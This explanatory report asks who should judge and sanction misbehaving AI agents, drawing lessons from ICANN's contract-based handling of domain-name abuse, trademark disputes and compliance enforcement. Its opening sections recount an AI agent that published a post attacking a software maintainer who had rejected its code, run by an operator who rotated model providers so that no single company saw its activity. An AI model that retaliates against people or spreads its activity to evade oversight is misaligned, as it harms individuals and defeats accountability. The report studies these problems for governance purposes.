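# Who should judge and sanction misbehaving AI agents: lessons from the domain name system

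## Domain names, AI agents and the parties who can act against them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and on whose behalf it acts. Many agents work inside a single company, which can switch them off. Others work in an open ecosystem, where anyone may run an agent, agents of different operators interact without a common owner or gatekeeper, and no single body hears complaints. Somebody has to adjudicate, meaning decide on evidence whether an agent or its operator broke a rule, and impose sanctions such as suspensions, bans or fines. It is mostly unsettled who should do either.

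The domain name system, which gives websites their addresses, has faced a similar problem for more than 25 years and deals with misused names largely through private contracts. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is at the top of those contracts. It is a non-profit founded in 1998. Esther Dyson, its founding chair, reports that people now ask whether ICANN should be a model for governing AI, and calls her reaction "complicated".

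A case from February 2026 shows the difficulties a person harmed by an agent can face. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small change to matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, turned it down. Willison (2026) noted that week that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that nobody had claimed responsibility for it.

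The operator came forward anonymously after six days. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had given the agent its own accounts on a virtual machine and switched it between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything it was doing. The operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account up as a public record. The agent's activity on GitHub then stopped. Until the operator came forward, Shambaugh could not have asked anyone who controlled the agent itself to shut it down.

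### The contract chain behind a domain name

A domain name is a readable label, such as example.org, that computers translate into the numerical address of a machine. A website's pages are stored on a server, which often belongs to a web hosting company, and a browser uses the name only to find that server.

ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* describes the parties involved in registering a domain name. The part of a name after the last dot is the top-level domain, and each top-level domain has a registry that keeps the master list of names under it. The public buys names from a registrar, which is a company ICANN has accredited to register them, or from a reseller working under a registrar. Resellers have no accreditation of their own, and the registrar remains responsible for what they sell. The buyer becomes the registrant, the holder of the name. According to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration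 Process* (2023), there are more than two thousand accredited registrars.

Rules pass down this chain from one contract to the next. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) with the American company Verisign, dated 22 July 2026 and covering the top-level domain .web, shows how:

- Verisign must follow ICANN's "consensus policies", including ones that do not exist yet, provided ICANN adopts them by the set procedure and on a limited list of topics.
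- Apart from names it withholds from use, Verisign may accept registrations only through accredited registrars.
- Verisign must require those registrars to put a prohibition in their own contracts with customers. It covers malware, botnets, phishing, piracy, trademark and copyright infringement, fraud, counterfeiting and anything else contrary to applicable law, and the consequences must include suspension of the name.

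Suspension is a setting that stops a domain name from resolving, so nothing can be reached through that name. Registrants accept this penalty in advance when they agree to the terms of an online purchase, even if they have never dealt with ICANN.

The registrar's contract with ICANN adds obligations for both registrants and registrars. Under the 2013 wording on ICANN's *Accredited Registrars* page, every registrant must supply accurate contact details, and failing to answer a registrar's questions about them for more than fifteen days is a ground for suspending or cancelling the name. Registrants can keep these details out of public view through a privacy service, but a registrar that offers one must still keep the name and address the customer gave. Those details may be false, but the rules are meant to ensure that someone in the chain knows who holds the name. Registrants also agree that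 they can lose the name through a dispute procedure, and registrars must comply with the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), the out-of-court process for trademark complaints.

These rules needed no legislation, because anyone who wants a working name under .org or .web has to get it through the chain and agree to the terms at every link. Each party also has something to lose. ICANN may audit Verisign up to twice a year and can end the .web contract over serious breaches, while a registrant can lose the name. According to ICANN At-Large, which represents individual users within ICANN, policies that the community develops by consensus alter the contracts, and a compliance department at ICANN enforces them. The rules can therefore change without everyone signing again. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says the American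 government's actual objective for the domain name system in the 1990s was government by private contract. Ordinary law still applies, and registrants accept the jurisdiction of the courts where they live and where the registrar is located.

A web host that only rents out server space needs no contract with ICANN, and ICANN may not regulate what websites contain. *DNS Abuse RY Choice of Action* (2021), a guide to registries' options, points out that registries hold no content and cannot delete any. Removing a page is a job for whoever hosts it, while a registry can only make the whole domain name stop working or leave it alone. Cooperation between the domain name industry and web hosts is still weak. At GNSO's *ISPCP Outreach Session* (2026), held in June, a speaker from the internet industry association eco said that registries talk to registries and registrars to registrars, and that hosting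 companies and payment firms are hard to bring in.

A person who loses money to a phishing site can report the domain name, but they too have no rights under the contracts that forbid phishing. Heineman and Demetriou (2021), writing to ICANN's board for the registries and registrars, stressed that both of ICANN's standard contracts exclude third-party beneficiaries.

### Why .uk is different

Country-code domains such as .uk, .de and .jp largely fall outside the chain because they existed before ICANN did. *Overview policies, related guidance, and practices relevant for ccTLDs* (2025), from the ccNSO, ICANN's body for country-code managers, limits that body's binding policy to the handling of data in the root-zone database, the master record of all top-level domains. Everything else the ccNSO produces for these managers is voluntary.

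ICANN's relationship with Nominet, the registry for .uk, rests on a pair of letters. In them, the two agreed that policy for a country's domain should normally be set locally, under national law, and that the letters would create no liability between them (ICANN, 2006). Nominet offered US$85,000 for the first year "purely on a voluntary basis". The payments have stayed discretionary, and Murphy (2024) reported in *UK and Israel cut ICANN funding* that Nominet had reduced its contribution from $225,000 to $150,000. *Resources for Country Code Managers* says that ICANN's relations with country-code registries are more complex than those with other registries, partly because national governments have a recognised role in setting policy for their own country's domain.

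The .uk domain still has rules. Nominet's *Developing .UK Policy* lists the registry's contracts with registrants and registrars, which Nominet revises through its own consultations. The proposed changes covered in its *2025 Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) include new abuse clauses "aligned with those negotiated in the ICANN community". Nominet can therefore copy ICANN's rules, but ICANN cannot order it to adopt them. ICANN gained power through contracts with companies that needed something from it, whereas the country-code managers already had their places in the root. Anyone hoping to build a similar chain of contracts for AI agents would have to ask what agents or their operators need badly enough to sign a contract to get it.

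### The parties behind an agent

An agent combines parts from different suppliers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, as an open-source framework that connects a language model to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels. Another party trained the model, and a third may be running it. Six kinds of party can matter, and most of them can be identified in the Rathbun case from Shambaugh's account.

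| Party | What it contributes | In the Rathbun case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the AI model | More than one model, used in turn |
| Provider of access | Runs the model and answers the agent's requests over the internet | Several companies, each seeing part of the activity |
| Host | Supplies the machine on which the agent software runs | A virtual machine; its owner is not public |
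| Operator | Gives instructions and sets up accounts | One anonymous person |
| Platforms | Sites where the agent acts | GitHub, and early on Moltbook, a social network for agents |
| Agent registry | Gives the agent a name or credential that it can withdraw | None appears in the account |

One company may have several of these roles. For example, a developer often sells access to its own model, and an operator may own the host machine.

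Each party can withdraw its own contribution but can usually do little else. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, Wikipedia's editors banned an agent that had been adding articles, and it went on to publish blog posts complaining about the ban. The ban worked, but it could apply only on Wikipedia. An access provider can close an operator's account, but Rathbun's operator was already rotating between providers. These companies have terms of service, but they have no common contract above them through which a single rule would bind the provider, the host, the platform and the operator.

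*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) draws the same contrast between agents inside a business, which have a central controller, and OpenClaw agents, which individuals run on varied hardware and which are connected only by shared protocols. Ruan cites a count of more than 135,000 publicly exposed OpenClaw installations in 82 countries. This figure measures poor security more than misconduct, but it gives an idea of how scattered the operators are.

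### When the model runs at home

Operators can run the agent software, the model, or both on their own computers, and who can intervene depends on which they run. Axios (2026) reported that anyone can download the OpenClaw agent software and run it on their own servers, and *Agents Unleashed* describes hobbyists buying Mac Minis for this purpose until the computers sold out. Such an agent may still depend on a model in a company's data centre, in which case every step it takes requires a request that the company can refuse.

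The other is the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it behaves. If the developer publishes them, an operator with a powerful enough machine can download a copy and run it without sending requests to anyone else. The operator is then also the host and the access provider, and the developer cannot switch the model off. CCStartup's *The rise of Moltbook* (2026) describes the situation: "No usage monitoring. No terms of service. No kill switch." It warns that companies selling access to models can intervene now but may lose that ability as the technology moves beyond their control.

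The agent still needs an internet connection and accounts on the platforms where it posts, trades or submits code. Its internet provider and those platforms can act against it however the model runs, and so can a court, if anyone can find the operator.

### Four separate jobs

Enforcing rules against AI agents involves at least four tasks: making the rule, finding the facts, imposing the sanction and hearing the appeal. Proposals for policing agents often treat these as a single task. One body can do several of them, but they can also be divided among different bodies, and a body that is good at one may be poorly suited to another.

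The .web contract separates judging some breaches from choosing the remedy. If someone alleges that Verisign has broken its public interest commitments, which include the duty to pass the abuse prohibition down to registrars, a panel can determine whether it did. ICANN then chooses the remedy, up to ending the contract. The contract expressly preserves Verisign's right to challenge remedies under a different set of duties, which protect trademark owners and other rights holders. Ruan's scheme for agent societies likewise separates legislation, judging and enforcement. Ruan checked the OpenClaw ecosystem against 64 yes-or-no indicators of institutional capacity and found at most 19% of them present, with plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. This broad pattern is more informative than the percentage, which depends heavily on the sociological theory behind the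 checklist.

In the Rathbun case, nobody had been assigned any of the four roles. The agent's configuration file contained a single "real rule", a crude instruction to behave decently and not leak private information. The victim, Shambaugh, did the fact-finding. He studied the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity, its writing style and the shape of its apostrophes. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He had no activity logs from outside GitHub and could not verify the operator's story. The decision to switch the agent off lay with the operator, who was also the chief suspect, and neither side could appeal.

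Shambaugh rightly warns that personalised defamation is now easy to produce and hard to trace, whichever scenario is true, and argues that the exact scenario therefore hardly matters. It would matter a great deal to a body deciding on a penalty, because ordering an attack is different from failing to supervise an agent.

### Names point, agents act

The comparison with domain names has a basic weakness, because a domain name is a passive pointer, whereas an agent acts, can be copied and can change. Dyson, who advises a group bidding to run a .agent domain and so has a stake in the question, calls domain names "inactive bits of text linked to websites". Agents negotiate with people and other agents. Suspending example.org suspends it everywhere because there can be only one, but shutting down one instance of an agent leaves any copies running.

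The harder problem may be that agents change. A sanction against "the agent" might fall on something that differs in important ways from whatever broke the rule. Rathbun's operator could swap the agent's underlying model at will, and the agent had permission to edit the file that defined its personality. The operator could not say when two of the more combative lines had been added to that file.

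Dyson proposes tying each agent to people, who, unlike software, can be held to account. Under the domain contracts, a registrant who lets someone else use a name must similarly accept liability for harm done with it, unless they identify the user within seven days of receiving reasonable evidence of that harm. Shambaugh had such evidence within hours of the post going up, but there was no registrant to send it to.

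## How an abuse complaint leads to a domain's suspension

A person who receives a phishing message can report the domain name in it to the registrar that sold the name. Until 2024, ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish a contact for such reports and to investigate them, but not to stop the abuse. Amendments that took effect on 5 April 2024 added a duty to stop abuse to ICANN's standard contracts, the Registrar Accreditation Agreement and the Registry Agreement. The duty covers only what ICANN defines as DNS abuse: malware, phishing, botnets (networks of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely), pharming (secretly redirecting people to fraudulent sites) and spam that delivers any of these. It does not cover a web page that attacks someone's reputation, like the post about Scott Shambaugh.

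### One phishing report, step by step

ICANN's *Advisory* on the amendments includes an example of how a registrar might comply. People receive emails and texts that seem to come from a large bank and ask them to follow a link to unlock their accounts. The link leads to a copy of a bank's login page, and somebody reports the domain name to its registrar.

The registrar must have an email address or web form for abuse reports that is easy to find from its homepage, and the form must not require a login. The registrar must also send or display a receipt that identifies the registrar, the reported domain name and the date. The reporter may need this receipt later, because ICANN rejects complaints about a registrar from people who cannot show that they reported the name to the registrar first.

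Next, the registrar must decide whether it has "actionable evidence", by which ICANN means enough readily available information to reasonably determine that someone is using the name for DNS abuse. A useful report contains the full address of the fake page and a screenshot showing which company it imitates. The registrar must investigate even if the report is incomplete, and should consider what it can reasonably see for itself, such as the page and the customer's account activity. In the example, it finds that the login page is the name's only public page, the customer is new and the name is five days old.

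Section 3.18.2 of the registrar's contract then requires the registrar to "promptly" take appropriate steps that are "reasonably necessary to stop, or otherwise disrupt" the abuse. Here the registrar stops the abuse by suspending the name within two business days of the report.

Disruption is the gentler option, used mainly when a domain belongs to an innocent person or company. In another of ICANN's examples, a phishing page sits at city.autobrand.tld, an address that seems to belong to one franchisee of a car dealership. The parent domain, autobrand.tld, is three years old and is used for the company's email and several other franchisees' sites. The registrar cannot suspend the subdomain alone, and suspending the whole domain would take down the email and the other sites too. The registrar concludes that someone has probably hacked the site and asks the company to remove the page by a set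 date.

The registrar therefore has to judge intent as well as harm, using indirect signs such as the age of the domain and what else is on the site. A body judging AI agents would have to distinguish hijacked agents from those whose operators set them up to defraud people. A long, harmless record might likewise suggest that an agent was hijacked, but only if the agent had kept one identity throughout.

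Registries have a lighter duty than registrars. Under Specification 6 of their contract, they must act "to contribute to stopping, or otherwise disrupting" the abuse, and a registry can meet the minimum by sending the domain name and the evidence to the registrar. ICANN reasons that the registrar is often better placed to deal with its own customer, but that a registry may be best placed to handle threats that span many registrars.

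Neither contract defines "promptly" in days. ICANN expects more attentiveness when the potential harm is greater, and a registrar must be able to explain its timing if asked. The periods in the examples are only illustrations. This flexibility makes sense because cases differ so much, but it gives victims no deadline to cite. In October 2026, the governments that advise ICANN noted that malicious names in some campaigns are often active only very briefly, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*, an article in a German newsletter on domain names. A registrar that takes two business days may therefore comply fully and still act after most of the damage is done.

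### What each measure breaks

ICANN's guidance covers holds, transfer locks and sinkholes, and leaves registrars and registries free to choose other measures. Deletion and forced transfer are also technically possible.

| Measure | How it works | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar hold ("clientHold") | The registrar stops the name from resolving | The website, email and all subdomains, including innocent ones |
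| Registry hold ("serverHold") | The registry does the same, and only the registry can lift it | The same services |
| Transfer lock | The registrar blocks a move to another registrar | Nothing for visitors, but the registrant cannot escape a hold by moving the name |
| Deletion | The registrar or registry ends the registration | The website and email; someone else, or the same abuser, may later register the name |
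| Forced transfer | The name moves to another registrar or holder | The registrant's control; the site may keep running until the new holder changes the settings |
| Sinkhole | The registry points the name to different name servers, the machines that hold its address records | The original website and email; traffic goes to a destination the abuser did not choose |

A hold is usually the obvious choice for a name registered for phishing, because nothing legitimate depends on it and the registrar can reverse a mistake. Sinkholes suit botnets. Some malware generates long lists of domain names by formula, and infected machines try them one after another to find their controller. In ICANN's example, police bring such a list to a registry, which redirects the names that already exist and creates the others itself so that the criminals cannot register them. Creating names this way ordinarily requires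 ICANN's permission, which ICANN may grant retroactively to avoid delaying the operation.

### What the registrant is owed

Section 3.18.2 does not require a registrar to warn the registrant before suspending a domain. ICANN mentions contacting the registrant as something a registrar might choose to do when a domain has been hacked. In the bank example, the registrar suspends the domain without contacting its customer. This makes sense for phishing, because a warning would give a criminal time to move.

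The lack of an appeal afterwards is harder to justify. ICANN's contracts do not require registries or registrars to give registrants any way to contest a suspension for abuse. This point came up in a panel discussion at ICANN's October 2026 meeting in Bali. Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber* reports this from a blog post by Polina Malaja, policy director of CENTR, the association of European country-code registries. According to CENTR, registries and registrars see no need for such a requirement. CENTR itself considers a right to object, clear terms and transparent procedures part of the minimum standard wherever no public authority took part in the decision.

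Some registrars voluntarily offer customers a way to seek review of a suspension. *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, published by the registrar NiceNIC, tells customers how to check whether a name is under review or restricted and advises them to respond quickly with proof that they have fixed the problem. Under this kind of arrangement, the company that suspended the name reviews its own decision, and other registrars may not offer any review.

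The contracts therefore give the person who complains a receipt and a way to complain to ICANN if the registrar does not act, but they give the registrant no matching right to challenge the outcome. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* argued that ICANN's new policy work on abuse was a chance to build in concrete human rights safeguards. CENTR expects a separate policy process on appeals, but by early November 2026 the council that would have to start one had not decided to do so. A system for AI agents modeled on this one would also lack an appeal unless its designers included one from the start.

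### When a registrar ignores the report

ICANN's compliance department handles complaints about registrars and registries that fail to act. It decides whether the company complied with its contract, and any penalty applies to the company. When the department opens a case about a registrar, the registrar must explain either why the evidence was not actionable or what action it took, when, and why that was prompt enough.

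A registrar that does not respond adequately can receive up to three notices, followed by a formal notice of breach. If it does not cure the breach, ICANN can terminate the contract or suspend the registrar's accreditation, which prevents it from registering new names. According to ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025), a registrar with a critical problem that needs an immediate fix receives an "escalated notice", and may receive a breach notice if it does not answer adequately.

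Few cases reach the later stages of this process. From June 2025 to May 2026, ICANN (2026) recorded 203 first notices to registrars about phishing, 40 second notices and six third notices, plus 18 escalated notices and one notice of breach. It sent no suspension or termination notices over DNS abuse in that period. Of the 202 phishing cases that ICANN resolved, registrars had suspended the name in 136, and in another 44 the registrars did not have actionable evidence.

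On 2 June 2026, ICANN published totals for the first two years of the new duties. According to NiceNIC's summary, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations between April 2024 and April 2026 and resolved more than 480. About 66% led to action that stopped the abuse, and another 8% led to action that disrupted it. The investigations directly contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive domain names.

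It is hard to infer a trend from these totals. ICANN had opened 330 investigations in the first year, so it opened only about 200 in the second. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* cautions that a higher or lower number of cases does not necessarily mean stronger or weaker enforcement. One investigation can concern a single domain name or a company's overall practices.

The .top registry illustrates the difference. Its domain had long been known for persistent abuse, but its contract did not require it to act on abuse until the amendments took effect. ICANN then issued a notice of breach, and the registry built new systems to comply. ICANN says this response led to action against hundreds of thousands of names and a marked fall in reported abuse. The two-year total of 25,000 evidently excludes most of those names. ICANN is assessing its own work here, but its evidence for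 the fall includes outside monitoring as well as its own measurements.

Until recently, ICANN used its harshest penalty, termination, mostly against registrars that had not paid, which is far easier to prove than a slow response to phishing. Jamie Hedlund, who leads ICANN's compliance department, reports in *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026) that it sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, primarily over accreditation fees.

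ICANN ended the accreditation of Trustname.com on 27 August 2026, after months of attempts to make the registrar act on phishing reports. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) calls the company a "bulletproof" registrar, meaning one that shelters abusive customers from complaints. Two months later in Bali, ICANN reported an open case against another registrar for failing to stop abuse quickly enough, according to Domain Brief. ICANN has therefore shown that it will use its strongest sanction, though a registrar that resists can keep operating for months first.

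### Why ICANN rejects most complaints

Between July 2025 and June 2026, ICANN (2026) closed 14,018 abuse complaints against registrars and classed 13,543 of them, or 97%, as invalid or out of scope. It sent the other 475 to the registrar concerned. ICANN closed 6,000 invalid complaints in May 2026 alone, but the share is still about 95% without that month.

The figures cover all complaints under section 3.18, including those about counterfeit goods, medicines, fraud, copyright and offensive websites, and complainants choose the categories. ICANN checks whether a complaint falls within its contracts and, if so, whether the registrar did its duty, not whether the reported activity took place. The figures therefore do not show that 97% of phishing reports are false.

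In May 2026 ICANN classed 5,034 phishing complaints as invalid, almost all for one of two reasons. In 2,853 cases someone had already suspended or disabled the domain name, and in 2,110 there was no evidence that anyone had first reported it to a registrar or registry. The same two reasons accounted for almost three-quarters of the rejections in the previous eleven months. Others concerned country-code domains, where ICANN has no power to act on such complaints, or came from people who did not supply the information it requested. Many of the rejected complaints may therefore have described real phishing that the registrar had already dealt with or had never heard about.

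The May figure probably reflects a surge in complaints the month before. Hedlund reported 4,420 new abuse complaints in April, the most to date, compared with a monthly average of 1,030 over the previous year. Nearly 4,000 of them were labeled "phishing", and the labels "fraud" and "trademark or copyright infringement" each appeared on almost as many, so at least 2,900 must have had all three. This pattern would fit bulk filing on behalf of brands, although Hedlund does not say who sent the complaints.

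ICANN has responded by contacting people who repeatedly submit many invalid complaints, publishing guidance on how to file a good complaint, and automating parts of the process. Anyone who handles complaints about AI agents should expect the same problem, probably sooner, because agents can write and send complaints themselves at almost no cost.

ICANN receives far fewer complaints about registries, but the pattern is similar. It lists 455 DNS abuse complaints against registries for 2025 and closed 427 of them before sending a first notice. The rest led to 17 first notices and one escalated notice.

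### Auditing registries without waiting for complaints

ICANN also audits companies on its own initiative. In January 2026, it published the results of its first registry audit under the new abuse duties (ICANN, 2026). It ​chose 21 top-level domains, including .top, .xyz, .shop and .app, partly for their high levels of reported abuse. The audit took a year and involved more than 1,800 documents.

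Twelve of the 21 audited registries received a "clean" report, meaning that no problem remained open. The other nine still had problems to fix, but none concerned DNS abuse. Four had released names that their contracts required them to reserve, and five had inaccurate or outdated tables for names in non-Latin scripts and other special characters. ICANN had also found some smaller failings on abuse, which the registries corrected before the audit closed. For example, four registries did not clearly give a postal address for abuse reports, and one kept statistics that left out what it had done about the abuse it found.

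The auditors also looked at how registries had handled actual reports. In most of the examples the registry acted within a day, usually by suspending names registered for abuse and referring hacked ones to the registrar. Because the registries supplied the examples themselves, the audit is better evidence that they have working procedures than that they follow them every time. The audit also could not measure how much abuse remained, which requires outside studies.

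Some registries objected to their frequent appearance in abuse rankings, arguing that the rankings often count reports instead of separate incidents and may not credit a fast response. ICANN is now designing regular checks that partly address these objections. Its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) measures success partly by the reduction in how long reported abusive names stay online over the two quarters after a review. That would give the public a better measure of harm than the number of notices does.

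### Checking a customer's other names

The 2024 duties apply to one name at a time. If a criminal registers fifty names and someone reports one, the registrar must deal with that name but has no contractual duty to look for the other forty-nine. The criminal can keep using each of those until someone reports it.

A working group of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic top-level domains, proposed a remedy on 18 August 2026. Under GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), a registrar with actionable evidence against one name would have to carry out an "associated domain check". The main steps are as follows:

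- The evidence may concern abuse that has stopped or that comes and goes, so a criminal could not avoid the check by taking a page offline. Hacked names do not trigger one.
- The registrar looks for linked names among those it manages itself. Links can include a shared account or customer, similar spellings or common name servers.
- It investigates whether anyone is using the linked names for DNS abuse. A link is a reason to look at a name, and the registrar decides separately whether to act against it.
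- It must start promptly, again with no fixed deadline, and be able to document what it did.

Registrars would not have to collect new data for these checks or routinely search every customer's portfolio. ICANN would review the policy after two years.

ICANN's research gives the proposal some support. Its technical staff searched public data for registrations related to newly registered names that appeared on abuse blocklists during one week in September 2025. OSIR's *ICANN* (2026) reports that 56.4% of the malicious names had at least one associated name. The most productive method, which looked for names created within hours of each other with the same registrar and name servers, found links for 32.6% of the sample. The researchers then filtered the results by how similar the names were. The 56.4% is the share of cases with something to investigate, and a link alone does not prove that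 the other name is abusive.

OSIR, a registrar that markets itself as "AI-native" and so has a commercial interest in automated registration, warns that these signals look a lot like ordinary automation. A company launching a brand in twenty countries may also register many similar names within seconds. Registrars could make fewer mistakes than the researchers, because they can see customer accounts as well as public data. But the working group lists ways that customers could still be linked by mistake. Unrelated customers may share a reseller or a privacy service, and one shared attribute does not establish common control.

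Most of the disagreement has been about safeguards. Business Constituency (2026), a submission from ICANN's group for business users, proposes that a registrar begin the check once it has confirmed abuse, because unverified reports can be incomplete or wrong. ISPCP, the group for internet service providers, also asks for a meaningful evidence threshold and warns that treating hacked names like malicious ones would be unjust to innocent registrants. Some members of the working group thought compliance with local law would not protect personal data well enough, because some countries have poor privacy laws.

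The proposal does little for registrants harmed by a check. The group's charter included the question of whether they should have remedies, but none of the eight recommendations creates one. According to a summary in GNSO (2026), some participants at a meeting in May noted that existing mechanisms may not offer sufficiently transparent remedies, while others thought that remedies for suspension belonged in a future policy process. The lack of a remedy is a serious omission because the policy would lead registrars to examine more names that nobody has complained about. In its own human rights assessment, the group expects limited adverse effects because of the evidence threshold and the instruction to act proportionately.

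The policy would also have each registrar check only the names registered through it. If a criminal spread fifty names over ten registrars, each check would cover only a few of them. Governments have asked registrars to share information, which would help them find some of the other names, but a mistaken link would then have consequences at more registrars. Operators of AI agents could likewise spread their agents across several providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with models. A rule for checking an operator's other agents would therefore be easy to evade unless the providers exchanged information.

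The working group's leaders recorded full consensus on every part of the proposal except the guidance on safeguards and the plan to measure effectiveness. The committee representing individual internet users objected to a full-consensus designation for those two parts. A 40-day public consultation followed. CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* describes broad support, with calls for safeguards so that weak links do not lead to action against legitimate names. According to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*, the group planned to start reviewing the comments in Bali. Governments meeting there urged ICANN to have the rules in place before the next round of new top-level domains goes live.

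The group still has to write a final report, which needs the approval of the GNSO's council and then ICANN's board. If both approve it, the checks will become a consensus policy and bind every accredited registrar under its existing contract.

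## How disputes over domain names are decided

A registrar that finds a phishing page can suspend its customer's domain name without warning, but a trademark owner who wants to take over somebody else's name must use a slower procedure, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). The registrant sees the complaint, has at least 20 days to answer it and receives a decision with reasons. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, designed the UDRP to deal with cybersquatting, the registration of domain names to exploit other people's trademarks. ICANN adopted it in 1999.

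ICANN leaves these cases to five organisations it has approved, known as providers, which administer complaints and appoint the panelists who rule on them. The largest is WIPO, followed by the Forum, an American organisation formerly called the National Arbitration Forum (NAF).

### What the complainant must prove

Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999), a complainant has to prove all of the following:

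- The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
- The registrant has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
- The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The policy gives examples of bad faith, such as registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit, or using it to attract customers who mistake the site for the trademark owner's. It also allows registrants to defend themselves by showing that they were using the name for a genuine business before they heard of the dispute, are commonly known by it, or are making fair, noncommercial use of it.

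### From complaint to transfer

ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013) and the policy itself set a deadline for almost every step.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The registrar locks the name and confirms who holds it | 2 business days after the provider's request |
| The provider sends the complaint to the registrant | 3 days after receiving the fee |
| The registrant responds | 20 days, plus 4 on request |
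| The provider appoints a single panelist | 5 days after the response or the missed deadline |
| The panel decides | 14 days after its appointment |
| The provider sends out the decision | 3 business days |
| The registrar waits in case the registrant sues | 10 business days |
| The registrar transfers or cancels the name | No fixed limit |

The complainant chooses the provider and pays the fee, unless only the registrant asked for three panelists, in which case each side pays half. For a complaint about one to five names, WIPO charges $1,500 for a single panelist, who receives $1,000 of it, and $4,000 for three.

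Legal fees are usually higher than the filing fee. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices* (Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a complainant with a lawyer spends about $4,600 on average, assuming a flat legal fee of $3,000. It puts the average cost of a trademark opposition case in 2023 at $168,000.

The lock stops the registrant from transferring the name, but the website and email keep working. The registrar is not allowed to tell the registrant about the case until the lock is on. Registrars can act quickly. In a case over grinderscape.org, WIPO (2026) asked the registrar on 1 June to verify who held the name, and the registrar replied the same day.

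The registrar's answer also identifies any registrant who used a privacy service, and WIPO passes this on to the complainant. Since March 2026, WIPO has kept only $100 of the fee if the complainant withdraws before WIPO formally notifies the registrant. WIPO's explanation is that complainants sometimes discover, once they know who the registrant is, that the registrant has a good defence, such as a surname that matches the domain. The law firm REVERA objects, in *WIPO's new fee structure creates privacy disclosure risk for domain registrants* (2026), that a complainant could use the refund to unmask a registrant cheaply. Complainants must certify that they have no improper purpose, but a registrant has little chance to contest this if the case ends before notification.

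If neither side wants three panelists, the provider alone picks a single panelist from its list. For a panel of three, each side proposes three candidates, and the provider tries to appoint one from each set. The provider then offers both sides a list of five candidates for the third seat and must balance their preferences when choosing one.

Panels decide cases on documents and hold hearings only in exceptional cases. If the registrant does not respond, the panel rules on the complaint alone. The complainant is not supposed to win automatically, but *Who Decides "Default" NAF UDRP Cases?* points out that the panel may draw adverse inferences from the registrant's silence.

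A panel can only order the registrar to cancel the name or transfer it to the complainant; it cannot award damages. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the order. If the registrant sends proof within that time that it has sued the complainant, the registrar takes no action until the court case ends. Every complainant must agree in advance to the jurisdiction of a court where the registrar or the registrant is located. Sorkin (2001) noted that the UDRP had no appeal mechanism other than going to court, which a small but significant number of registrants had done.

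Cases often run behind schedule. Adjibi and colleagues found that WIPO appointed only 11% of single panelists on time, compared with 51% at the Forum. According to *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* (2026) by GigaLaw, a law firm that tracks these cases, a decision typically comes about two months after filing.

After a decision, registrars take a median of 24 business days to hand over a name, as measured by when its name servers change. Adjibi and colleagues found that more than 2,700 names flagged as malicious by at least one security scanner stayed with the losing registrant for up to four months after the decision. WIPO now sells a one-month service for $4,000, but a month is still too slow for most phishing.

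### A cheaper procedure that few people use

ICANN's Uniform Rapid Suspension system (URS) is cheaper and usually faster for trademark owners than the UDRP, but it requires stronger proof, and a successful complainant gets only a temporary suspension of the name.

Few trademark owners use the URS. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) counted 25 URS decisions in the second quarter of 2025, against 2,077 under the UDRP. Those 25 decisions covered 44 names, and panels suspended 43 of them, so the higher standard of proof rarely prevented suspension once someone filed a complaint. GigaLaw attributes the low numbers to the standard of proof, the temporary remedy and the fact that the URS does not cover .com, where most disputes arise. The remedy is temporary because a suspended name may become available again, whereas a transferred name belongs to the complainant. These explanations are hard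 to separate, but trademark owners evidently do not choose a procedure on price and speed alone.

### Complainants nearly always win

Providers issued 8,476 UDRP decisions in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026). WIPO, which also handles disputes under some country-code policies, had a record 6,282 cases. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports that 15% of these settled and panels denied the complaint in 5%. The rest ended in transfer or cancellation, so complainants won about 94% of decided cases.

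In the second quarter of 2025, the Forum's panels ordered the transfer or cancellation of 93% of disputed names, compared with 95% at WIPO.

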